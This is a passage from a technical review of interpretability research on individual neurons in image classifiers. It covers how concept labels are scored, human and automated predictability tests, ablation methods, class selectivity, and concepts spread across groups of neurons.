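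Merging the three classes mostly addresses the objection about output classes, but a street scene containing a bus may have a different label and count as a false alarm. That could explain a precision of 0.53 for a good bus detector, but it could hardly explain a precision of 0 when 300 labelled buses were available. Some of these neurons may accurately detect something else, such as rows of windows, in which case Network Dissection mislabelled them. "Bus" is also only one concept, and neurons for other concepts might be more or less accurate.

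### Which scores can expose a wrong label?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves by taking neurons with known or well-fitting concepts and corrupting the concept labels in two ways. One test randomly removed half of the concept's images, which made the concept too narrow. The other doubled the number of images by adding random ones, which made it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

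Of 18 scores, only five fell for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. These five include intersection over union, the score used in Network Dissection, and the ordinary correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept.

When the researchers made a concept too broad, the share of top images that show it never fell, because adding images to a concept can't reduce the number of top images that belong to it. This is a basic problem with showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits, because "animal" fits any set of images that "dog" fits.

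Informedness has the opposite weakness when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron responds to 20 of 10,000 images, all of cats, including the only ten black cats in the dataset. For the label "black cat", the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 10 in 9,990, so informedness is 0.999. Intersection over union is only 0.5, because the label covers half of the images the neuron responds to.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose concepts are known, such as those in the output layer, by checking how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, intersection over union 0.81 and the share of top images 0.67. They suspect correlation does better because it uses the full range of activations, while the other two depend on a threshold that may not suit every neuron.

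They also warn against relying only on generated images, as the newest labelling methods largely do, because scores calculated from them tend to favour labels that are too narrow.

### Is the Network Dissection cut-off too low?

Freiesleben objects that Network Dissection sets its cut-off for a match at an intersection over union of 0.04 without explaining why, and that even its best examples reach only about 0.30. He is right about the cut-off but too harsh about the best examples. If a neuron's mask and a bed each cover 100 pixels and share 46 of them, nearly half of each region, the score is 46/154, or about 0.30. That is quite good for a coarse map enlarged to the size of a photograph.

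A score of 0.04 is well above chance. A mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, and if a concept covers 0.5% too, a random mask would score about 0.0025. Network Dissection picks the best of 1,197 concepts, which makes a high score by chance more likely, but it does the same for random mixtures of neurons, and those produced far fewer detectors. Passing the cut-off therefore supports the claim that a neuron responds to the concept more than a random mixture would, but not that it detects the concept accurately.

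A higher cut-off would help in some networks. In VGG-16, the two bus neurons with scores of 0.15 had 45 and 53 buses among their top 100 images, and the two with scores of 0.04 had 8 and 12. But the neuron in GoogLeNet with no buses had a score of 0.11, so a higher cut-off would not remove every bad label.

Freiesleben also objects to the detectors' coverage. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any neuron, while "airplane" matches up to 37 neurons. This is a good objection to the general claim that networks store human concepts in single neurons, but it has little bearing on the concepts that do match. The network may never have learned many of the unmatched concepts, because they don't help with its task. Network Dissection also keeps only the best concept for each neuron, so it leaves out any concept that passes the cut-off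 but is never a neuron's best match.

The 37 airplane neurons suggest that hit rates are so low partly because several neurons can divide a concept between them, as AlexNet's lamp neurons divide the types of lamp. Each neuron then misses most examples, even though together they may cover the concept well. False alarms need a separate explanation, which may be that many neurons are polysemantic.

### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

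All these tests need a list of concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) avoids this by asking people to predict a neuron's response. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate the neuron and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A neuron that detects wheels is not at a disadvantage in this test, because participants don't have to name anything and the test doesn't use output classes.

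The experiment covered 767 neurons in nine networks, with about 30 people answering for each neuron. It produced more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million.

People answered correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs. This is the expected score if they knew the answer for 60% of the pairs and guessed the rest. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the neurons easier to predict. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse.

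The 80% accuracy also depends on the choice being easy, because the two new images came from the extremes of the neuron's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with the same examples but less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile, and accuracy dropped sharply. A neuron's top images therefore help people much less to predict its response across most of its range.

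A perfect detector of a rare concept would also show this drop. If a neuron responds only to Monarchs, and fewer than 1% of images show one, then an image at the 99th percentile doesn't contain a Monarch for people to recognise. Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, partly answers this objection. A neuron that responded only to one concept should have such a peak, unless the concept is too rare for the peak to be visible.

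### Images made to activate a neuron

Researchers also try to identify a neuron's concept with feature visualization, or activation maximization. A program starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to maximize the neuron's activation. People then interpret the resulting synthetic image.

In the prediction experiment, synthetic pictures helped less than real photographs for every network on which the researchers tried them. At the 99th percentile, accuracy with synthetic pictures was close to guessing. Synthetic pictures worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small misleading changes to its input, but photographs still helped far more. The researchers did not use synthetic pictures for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make such pictures for these networks.

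Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 synthetic pictures for each neuron, made with an image generator to keep them realistic, and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 4.3% of the neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer and 3.1% of those in fc6. In the output layer, where each neuron stands for a known class, the figure was 59.3%.

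Each neuron in the output layer has a known class, yet the pictures were not clearly recognisable for four in ten of them, which shows how much the method itself misses. The hidden layers did far worse, but volunteers also had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. Many hidden neurons respond to these features, so the experiment underestimates how many respond to a nameable concept.

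When viewers agreed on an object in the fifth-layer pictures, it matched the class of the neuron's most activating photograph only 34% of the time, compared with 95% in the output layer. Some of the mismatches could again come from neurons that detect concepts that are not classes.

Freiesleben adds that the pictures depend on the starting image and on the exact goal given to the program. For one well-known neuron, different runs produced cat heads, the fronts of cars and bee bodies. These results may all be accurate if the neuron responds to all three things. But someone who sees only the cat heads will give the neuron the wrong label, so a single synthetic picture is weak evidence for any label. Freiesleben also thinks that strange, ambiguous pictures encourage people to see the concepts they expect.

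### Scoring 70 million neurons

Testing every neuron in a network with human participants is too expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look.

The task stays the same. For each of the two new images, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The further the correct image's result is above the other image's, the closer the estimated probability of a right answer is to 1. The neuron's score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs.

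The automatic and human scores had a correlation of 0.80 across the neurons from the human experiment. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the automatic score to choose the untested neurons in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 predicted to be easiest and hardest, and tested 236 new participants on them. Participants did best on the neurons predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

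The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human experiment found no such relationship when the examples were photographs, but it compared only nine networks. The best neurons scored about the same in every network, so most of the difference between networks came from the worst neurons. The networks with the widest spread of scores had a distinct group of neurons near chance. Neurons in wider layers tended to score higher.

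The finding that scale doesn't help held up in a much larger sample of 835 networks, dating up to 2024. All of them had at least a final round of training on ImageNet, so the result may not apply to networks trained for other purposes or to later networks.

A high score also doesn't mean that a neuron detects a concept. Zimmermann and colleagues found that neurons in a ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, apparently because many responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns to detect colours and basic shapes, then replaces these detectors with more complex ones. If so, some neurons in accurate networks may score lower because their concepts are harder to see in a few examples, even if they detect those concepts just as accurately.

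## Does the network rely on its concept neurons?

Even if neuron 115 were a perfect bed detector, the later layers might not use its output. Two studies from 2018 used ablation to test whether networks depend on such neurons, and their results seemed to conflict. One found that disabling highly selective neurons did no more harm than disabling others. The other found that disabling neuron 115 alone made the network much worse at recognizing youth hostels. The studies measured the damage differently, and the result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the neuron's activity.

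### Three ways to disable a neuron

To ablate a neuron, a researcher usually replaces its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the image. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero at every position of the map.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many images.
- Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another image, chosen at random.

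Suppose a neuron's activation is 20 in the five photographs out of 100 that show a bed, and 0 in the rest. Zero ablation changes the activation only in those five, where it signals that there is no bed. Mean ablation sets the activation to 1 in every photograph, a value the neuron never normally produces, so the later layers always receive weak evidence of a bed. Resampling usually sets it to 0, but in about one photograph in 20 it sets it to 20, which signals a bed that probably isn't there.

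*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can harm a network's performance. The replacement deletes information about the image, and the effect of that loss is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. The network may then treat the image as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. For example, setting a bed neuron to zero for a photograph of a bedroom may clearly signal that there is no bed while the neurons for pillows and bedside lamps remain active.

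A fourth method, optimal ablation, searches for the replacement constant that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the image can do less damage. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can beat the best constant. Resampling does the average damage of many constants, which can't be lower than the damage of the best one.

Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with the usual methods on GPT-2-small, a small language model, in the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They disabled components much larger than single neurons, one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as substituting the mean and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage done by the usual methods therefore came from false signals.

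These percentages may not carry over to image classifiers, where even the ranking of the methods by damage can differ. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that setting neurons to zero did significantly less damage in convolutional networks than setting them to their mean, probably because ReLU makes zero a normal value that many neurons take for most images. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the components by contrast all read from and write to a shared stream of numbers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) suggests that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later ones input unlike anything they normally receive.

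Zero isn't always a neutral value in an image classifier either. Hesse and colleagues found a Border Collie neuron that is suppressed when the picture contains a Leonberger, so setting this neuron to zero may have the same effect on later layers as adding a Leonberger to the picture. The researchers often saw this kind of suppression in the neurons they inspected, but it isn't clear how often it distorts ablation results.

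### When another neuron can take over

Redundancy makes a neuron look less important than it is, which is the opposite of the error that false signals cause. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* looked for redundancy in a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, by removing the 20 neurons in its first hidden layer one at a time and then in pairs. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the images of the digit 6 when either neuron was removed alone, but misclassified those same images when both were removed. Testing one neuron at a time would have missed most of what these two neurons do for that digit.

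### Selective neurons and overall performance

To find out why some networks do better than others on new images, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They then disabled more and more neurons in each network. The five networks that did best on new images withstood this better than the five that did worst. In separate experiments, networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels were more fragile than networks trained on the true labels. Morcos and colleagues concluded that networks that generalise well depend less on single neurons.

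They then asked whether selective neurons matter more than others. They measured each neuron's selectivity for its preferred class, using the index that Gale and colleagues later called CCMAS. They then set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how much the loss rose on test images. Loss is a measure of error that also reflects the network's confidence.

In a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, neurons' selectivity and the damage from ablating them had a rank correlation of 0.095, where 1 would mean that ablating a more selective neuron always did more damage. Many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when ablated. In a CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating others.

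Depth could explain part of the negative correlation, because neurons in early layers are less selective and disabling them does more damage. Morcos and colleagues therefore looked at each layer separately. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They got similar results when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which is also high for neurons that carry information about many classes.

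They warned that studying highly selective neurons may be a misleading way to understand a network. But they tested only selectivity for classes, and they said their results may not apply to neurons that respond to other features.

Averaging over all images also makes selective neurons look less important. If a neuron matters for only one of 1,000 equally large classes, disabling it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network never recognises that class again. Disabling a neuron that contributes a little to every class can easily lower it more. In the tiny digit network, for example, removing neuron 19 mainly hurt the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, while removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy on four digits by more than 80 points each and overall accuracy by 44.5 points.

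### Accuracy for each class

Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring accuracy for each class separately. When they disabled neuron 115 in the AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

A 23-point loss on youth hostels is compatible with an overall drop of only 0.2 points because youth hostels are one of 365 equally large classes. With 200 test images per class, the loss means 46 more mistakes among 73,000 images, which lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points. The loss on bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04 points, so the two classes account for about half of the overall drop.

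Other neurons showed the same pattern. Disabling one that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points, and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, disabling a neuron that responds to wheels mainly lowered accuracy on classes in which wheels are an important part. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, disabling a single neuron never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer, disabling the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

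The researchers also disabled neurons in groups. For each class, they first removed the neuron whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class, then kept removing whichever neuron reduced it most next. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The network's average accuracy started at only about 50%, so removing ten of the layer's 256 neurons destroyed most of its ability to recognise a class. Removing random neurons barely changed accuracy.

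### Does picking the worst class exaggerate the damage?

With 365 classes to choose from, one of them will look badly damaged by chance alone. Suppose that disabling a neuron turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, regardless of class. With 200 images, the change in a class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.04/200), or 1.4 percentage points. The largest of 365 such drops will typically be about three standard deviations. The worst class would therefore seem to lose about 4 points even if the neuron had no special role in recognising it. If 10% of the answers changed instead of 4%, the worst class would seem to lose almost 7. (Bau and colleagues give 100 test images per class for the same dataset, which would make these chance effects about 1.4 times as large.)

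The reported drops for the worst class are therefore probably a few points too high, and some of the neurons just above the 10-point mark may belong below it. But chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 23 points, let alone 50. It also wouldn't explain why the most affected classes fit the neuron's label, as youth hostels and bedrooms fit a neuron labeled "bed".

Zhou and colleagues found further evidence by using random mixtures of neurons as a control. They rotated the layer at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, set one of the mixed values to zero and rotated back. A rotation leaves the sum of the squared activations unchanged, so this removes as much activity, on average, as disabling a neuron. They measured the damage to the worst class in both cases, so chance should inflate both results by a similar amount. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, disabling single neurons did clearly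 more damage to the worst class than removing random mixtures, but overall accuracy differed very little.

The group experiment has a weaker control. Zhou and colleagues picked the most damaging neurons for each class but compared them with neurons picked at random. Searching 256 neurons for the most damaging one at each step will favor neurons that look damaging partly by chance, and they don't mention using separate images to choose the neurons and to measure the damage. A fairer comparison would run the same search on random mixtures of neurons. The drop of more than 40 points is too large to be mostly chance, but chance may have inflated it.

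The two studies may also disagree partly because their networks differed. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, while Zhou and colleagues' standard AlexNet did not include it. When Zhou and colleagues added it, disabling a single neuron did less damage to the worst-affected class. Morcos and colleagues similarly found that batch normalization made neurons less selective and networks more robust to ablation.

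### What predicts the damage?

Zhou and colleagues compared the damage from ablating each neuron with several of the neuron's properties. Ablating more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it did more damage to the worst-affected class. Ablating neurons with higher Network Dissection scores also did more damage to the worst-affected class, although that relationship was weaker, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" or "wheel" contributes to several classes.

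Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class a neuron's removal would hurt most. They trained a simple statistical model on neurons from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on the 512 fifth-layer neurons of two more. Using the neurons' Network Dissection scores for all the concepts, the model predicted the right class 38.7% of the time. A random guess would be right 0.3% of the time, though always guessing the most common answer might do somewhat better. They note that predictions from class selectivity were worse, at 38.1%, but this is a difference of three neurons. A neuron's concepts thus contain information about what the network uses it for, but the prediction was wrong for most neurons.

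Of the properties tested, only a neuron's weight norm, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, predicted more damage both overall and to the worst class. The norm has nothing to do with concepts, and it doesn't directly measure influence either. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten would make the norm ten times larger without changing the network's outputs or the neuron's importance. Training apparently tends to produce networks in which neurons with larger norms are more important.

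Chen, Yin and colleagues found in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) that the relationship between size and importance is much weaker for individual weights. They use "neuron" to mean the weight of a single connection, not a whole channel. Of the 10% of weights whose removal did the most damage, at most about a quarter were also among the largest 10%, compared with the tenth expected by chance. When they removed the largest 10% and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10 to 20 points below normal. Almost all of this lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%. These results are consistent with the finding about weight norms, because a channel's norm adds up all its weights and removing the channel removes them together.

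### Twenty neurons for each class

Bau and colleagues repeated the group experiment more carefully in 2020. They disabled neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places, which has 512 neurons in that layer. They ranked the neurons by how much disabling each one hurt the network's recognition of a class on the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups on separate images. This kept chance results on the test images from influencing which neurons they chose.

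They measured how well the network distinguishes one class from all the others by averaging its hit rate and specificity. Guessing gives 50% on this measure. Doubling the average and subtracting 1 gives the informedness. The table shows the results for "ski resort".

| Neurons removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Informedness | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 0.63 | 53.3% |
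| 4 most important | 64.0% | 0.28 | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 0.07 | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 0.55 | 2.1% |

Removing 20 neurons left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts but hardly changed its accuracy over all classes. When those 20 were the only neurons left in the layer, the network still recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before, with a score of 77.7%, but it could recognise little else. False alarms lower this score, so the network can't have reached it by answering "ski resort" to everything just because the remaining neurons favour that answer.

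The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, again close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 reduced accuracy by only 3.6 points on average. So for each class, most of the information that reaches the later layers passes through a few neurons in this layer.

This is good evidence that a small group of neurons is responsible for recognizing a class, but Bau and colleagues chose the neurons by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by their labels. For ski resorts, the labels do fit the class well, since the four most important neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

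To see whether this holds more generally, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which each neuron was among the four most important. Neurons important for many classes matched their concepts better than those important for one class or none. This supports the idea that the network recognises scenes by their objects, since objects such as trees appear in many kinds of scene, but it doesn't show that matching a concept makes a neuron important. A better test would be to remove 20 neurons chosen for their labels and compare the damage with that from removing 20 others with similar weights and activity but no clear label.

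Experiments with adversarial attacks avoid setting neurons to artificial values. An adversarial attack makes the network give a wrong answer by changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice. When an attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were those most important for the original class and the false one.

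### Choosing neurons by their label

Bau and colleagues chose neurons by label in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they disabled the 20 neurons in one layer that best matched trees, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed intact. The generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them. These neurons help to draw trees rather than detect them, so the result can't settle how a classifier works, but it shows that a concept label can identify neurons that have the expected effect.

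More recent results from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text, are mixed. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that disabling 23 neurons identified with "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style, though these neurons also carried information about unrelated concepts. Disabling 14 neurons identified with "dog" did not stop the model from drawing dogs. The paper concludes that such concepts are spread over the whole network, but the search may instead have missed some of the dog neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in a model that classifies sounds, disabling neurons specific to classical music and jazz had a clearer effect on those classes than disabling random neurons.

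### Used by this network or needed by any network?

Ablating the bed neuron (neuron 115) shows that one trained AlexNet uses it to recognise youth hostels, but not that every network needs a bed neuron to do so. The later layers learned their weights with neuron 115 present, so they may do badly without it even if a different network could recognise youth hostels in another way.

Retraining can largely make up for the loss of neurons. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers disabled a quarter of the neurons in an important layer of VGG-19 and then continued training. After one pass through the training images, the share of images for which the network's top five guesses included the right answer was within one percentage point of its original value. After repeated rounds had disabled about 80% of the layer, the network still recovered to within four points.

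Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet using dropout, which switched off a random half of the neurons in the fifth layer at each training step. This discourages the network from depending on any single neuron. The resulting network was only 2% less accurate, but disabling one neuron in that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer neurons there matched a concept. Disabling neurons in the fourth layer did more damage than before, which suggests that some of the specialization had moved there.

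Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, directly tested whether networks need selective neurons. They subtracted α times the neurons' average selectivity index from the loss that training minimizes. Training therefore reduces selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive.

They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Without the extra term, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. An index of 0.35 means that a neuron's mean activation over the other classes is about half its mean for the preferred class. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to 51.6%, and reducing selectivity further lowered accuracy below that level. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried,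 and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

On CIFAR-10, researchers reduced the class selectivity of neurons in a ResNet-20 by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, and the network lost only 2% in accuracy. They concluded that class selectivity in single neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to work well.

A low average selectivity index also limits how many neurons can respond only to a concept that several classes share. If a neuron responds equally to 20 of the 200 classes because they all contain wheels, and never responds to the others, its index is 0.83, so a network with an average of 0.12 can't have many such neurons. But the index uses the average of each activation map, so a neuron with moderate activity everywhere could have a low index and still peak sharply on wheels. Leavitt and Morcos didn't test whether their networks still had concept detectors of this kind.

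The researchers checked whether the selectivity had only moved from single neurons to mixtures of them by searching each layer for the most selective mixtures. Overall, these became less selective too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best mixtures were about as selective as in an ordinary network. This exception matters because object detectors are most common in late layers. There, the networks may have kept the same information but no longer aligned it with single neurons.

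In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. They followed ResNet-50 through its 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first pass. Over the next few passes, it fell again in the early and middle parts but stayed high in the last part.

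Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, with a much stronger penalty than Leavitt and Morcos had found harmful. The network ended up significantly less accurate when the penalty applied from the start of training, but its accuracy was almost normal when the penalty applied from the fifth pass through the training data onwards. Waiting for even one pass avoided most of the harm. They suggest that selective neurons in these layers are left over from early training, when such neurons give the later layers a crude shortcut to the answer. They present the shortcut as speculation, and they don't know why preventing it does lasting damage.

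Ranadive and colleagues' ablations of the fully trained network also help reconcile the earlier studies. In the early and middle parts, disabling the most selective neurons first did less damage than disabling neurons in random order, as Morcos and colleagues' results would suggest. In the last part, it did more damage. Ranadive and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so the importance of selective neurons in late layers isn't limited to the worst class. They removed many neurons together, which may be why they found an effect in the late layers where Morcos and colleagues, who removed one at a time, found none. Leavitt and Morcos mention a similar result from an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues, in which selectivity seemed unimportant when single neurons were removed but beneficial when many were.

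## Are concepts carried by groups of neurons?

Results suggest that a single neuron often carries only part of a network's information about a concept. For example, ResNet has up to 37 neurons for airplanes, and a VGG-16 needed only 20 neurons in its last convolutional layer to recognise ski resorts. To find the rest of the information, researchers have used labelled images to learn which neurons to combine, and have traced the connections between neurons by hand.

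### Learning which neurons to combine

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that at least some concepts must share neurons, because a layer has a few hundred neurons and a network that interprets complex scenes probably needs more concepts than that. They ran the Broden images from Network Dissection mainly through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they learned a weight for every neuron in a layer and compared this weighted combination with the best single neuron.

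To outline a concept in an image, they used this formula:

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is the activation of neuron k at one position in image x, and Tₖ is the neuron's 0.5% threshold from Network Dissection. The term 1[…] is 1 when the activation is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum is passed through σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as showing the concept if that number is above ½, which happens exactly when the sum is above zero. Setting one neuron's weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the single-neuron method.

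A second formula decides whether the concept is anywhere in the image. It uses each neuron's average activation over its map and adds a constant b:

f(x; w, b) = σ( b + Σₖ wₖ · mean Aₖ(x) )

The constant lets a combination of neurons detect a concept that none of them detects alone. In the earlier pair, one neuron responds to beds and waterfalls and the other to beds and trucks. Suppose each has an average activation of 1 in response to those things and 0 to everything else. With both weights at 1 and b at −1.5, the sum is 0.5 for a bed and −0.5 for a waterfall or a truck. The first formula can't do this with the same two neurons, because rejecting waterfalls and trucks would require both weights to be zero or negative, and the sum for beds then couldn't be above zero. It would need a third neuron with a negative weight, such as one that responds to waterfalls and trucks.

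Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and scored them on another. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron. It covers 682 concepts for outlining and 1,189 for detection.

| AlexNet layer | Outlining the concept | Detecting it in the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
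| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a single neuron is a special case of a combination. A combination should do worse only when its weights are learned badly, which explains most of the failures. Of the 133 concepts for which detection failed in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 training images, too few to set 256 weights reliably. For outlining, the failures also included very small objects.

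Combining neurons helped more in networks trained without human labels. In five AlexNets trained this way, combinations scored five to six times as high as the best single neuron, compared with two to four times in networks trained with labels. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in networks trained without labels, and Fong and Vedaldi's result suggests that some of the missing concepts were present but spread over more neurons.

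### How many neurons does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi kept only the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, and learned new weights for them. Outlining worked best with 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detection levelled off at about 15 neurons for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) uses a fixed group size of 16 in a simplified version of the method.

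The low scores for parts and materials may be partly due to limits of the learning procedure. Scores for those concepts fell when more neurons were available, even though adding neurons can't remove information. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable training.

The small number of neurons needed to detect a concept is still the best evidence here that neurons matter as units. A detection formula that uses the whole layer would work equally well after a random rotation of the layer, because its weights could rotate too. A high score with all 256 neurons therefore shows that the layer contains the information, but not how it is divided among the neurons. A high score with only 15 neurons is some evidence that a few neurons carry the information, since a random rotation would usually spread it over many more.

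The chosen neurons also tend to be the ones that match the concept on their own. In the fifth layer, neurons with higher individual scores had significantly larger positive weights for 82% of the concepts. So the single-neuron results of Network Dissection were more incomplete than wrong. A neuron labelled "dog" probably belongs to the group for dogs, and other neurons in the group can detect some of the many dogs it misses.

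Unlike the detection scores, the outlining scores cover only images that contain the concept. If the combination for "dog" also marked every cat, its mistakes on photographs without dogs would not lower its score. Single neurons are scored the same way, so comparing them with combinations may still be fair, but the scores can't show that a group is selective.

Many neurons belonged to more than one group. Some sharing is unavoidable, because 682 concepts are each matched to the best of at most a few hundred neurons. Sometimes the shared neuron also has a sensible description of its own. Neuron 66 in the fifth layer helps outline sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as selective for the torsos of farm animals.

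They also treated each concept's list of weights as a vector and compared the vectors. For outlining, the nearest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a similarity of 0.81 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For detection, it was "muzzle". Adding and subtracting vectors gave some appealing results. For example, "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", but with a similarity of only 0.17. The nearest of 682 random directions in a layer of 256 neurons would typically be about that close, so the only evidence in this example is that "sky" makes sense.

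### Describing one neuron with several concepts

A neuron shared by several concepts needs a label that can combine them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) scores labels by intersection over union, as Network Dissection does, but allows a label to be a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron's label is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

For example, suppose a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels, bullrings and tennis courts cover 500 pixels each, and the mask shares 200 pixels with each. The label "bullring" scores 200/1,300, or 0.15, and "bullring OR tennis court" scores 400/1,600, or 0.25.

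There are far too many possible formulas to test them all, so the search builds them up gradually. It starts with the best single concepts, adds one concept to each, keeps the ten highest-scoring formulas and repeats. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this shortcut can miss the best formula, and presents a search that is guaranteed to find it.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The average score was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Network Dissection's label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that neuron includes pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and scores 0.17.

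Some of this rise comes from the search itself, because allowing longer formulas keeps the shorter ones available, so the best score can't drop. Running the same search on random mixtures of a layer's neurons, as Bau and colleagues did with single labels, would show how much of the rise is due to the individual neurons. The scores also describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the method by dividing a neuron's activations into several ranges and looking for a formula for each.

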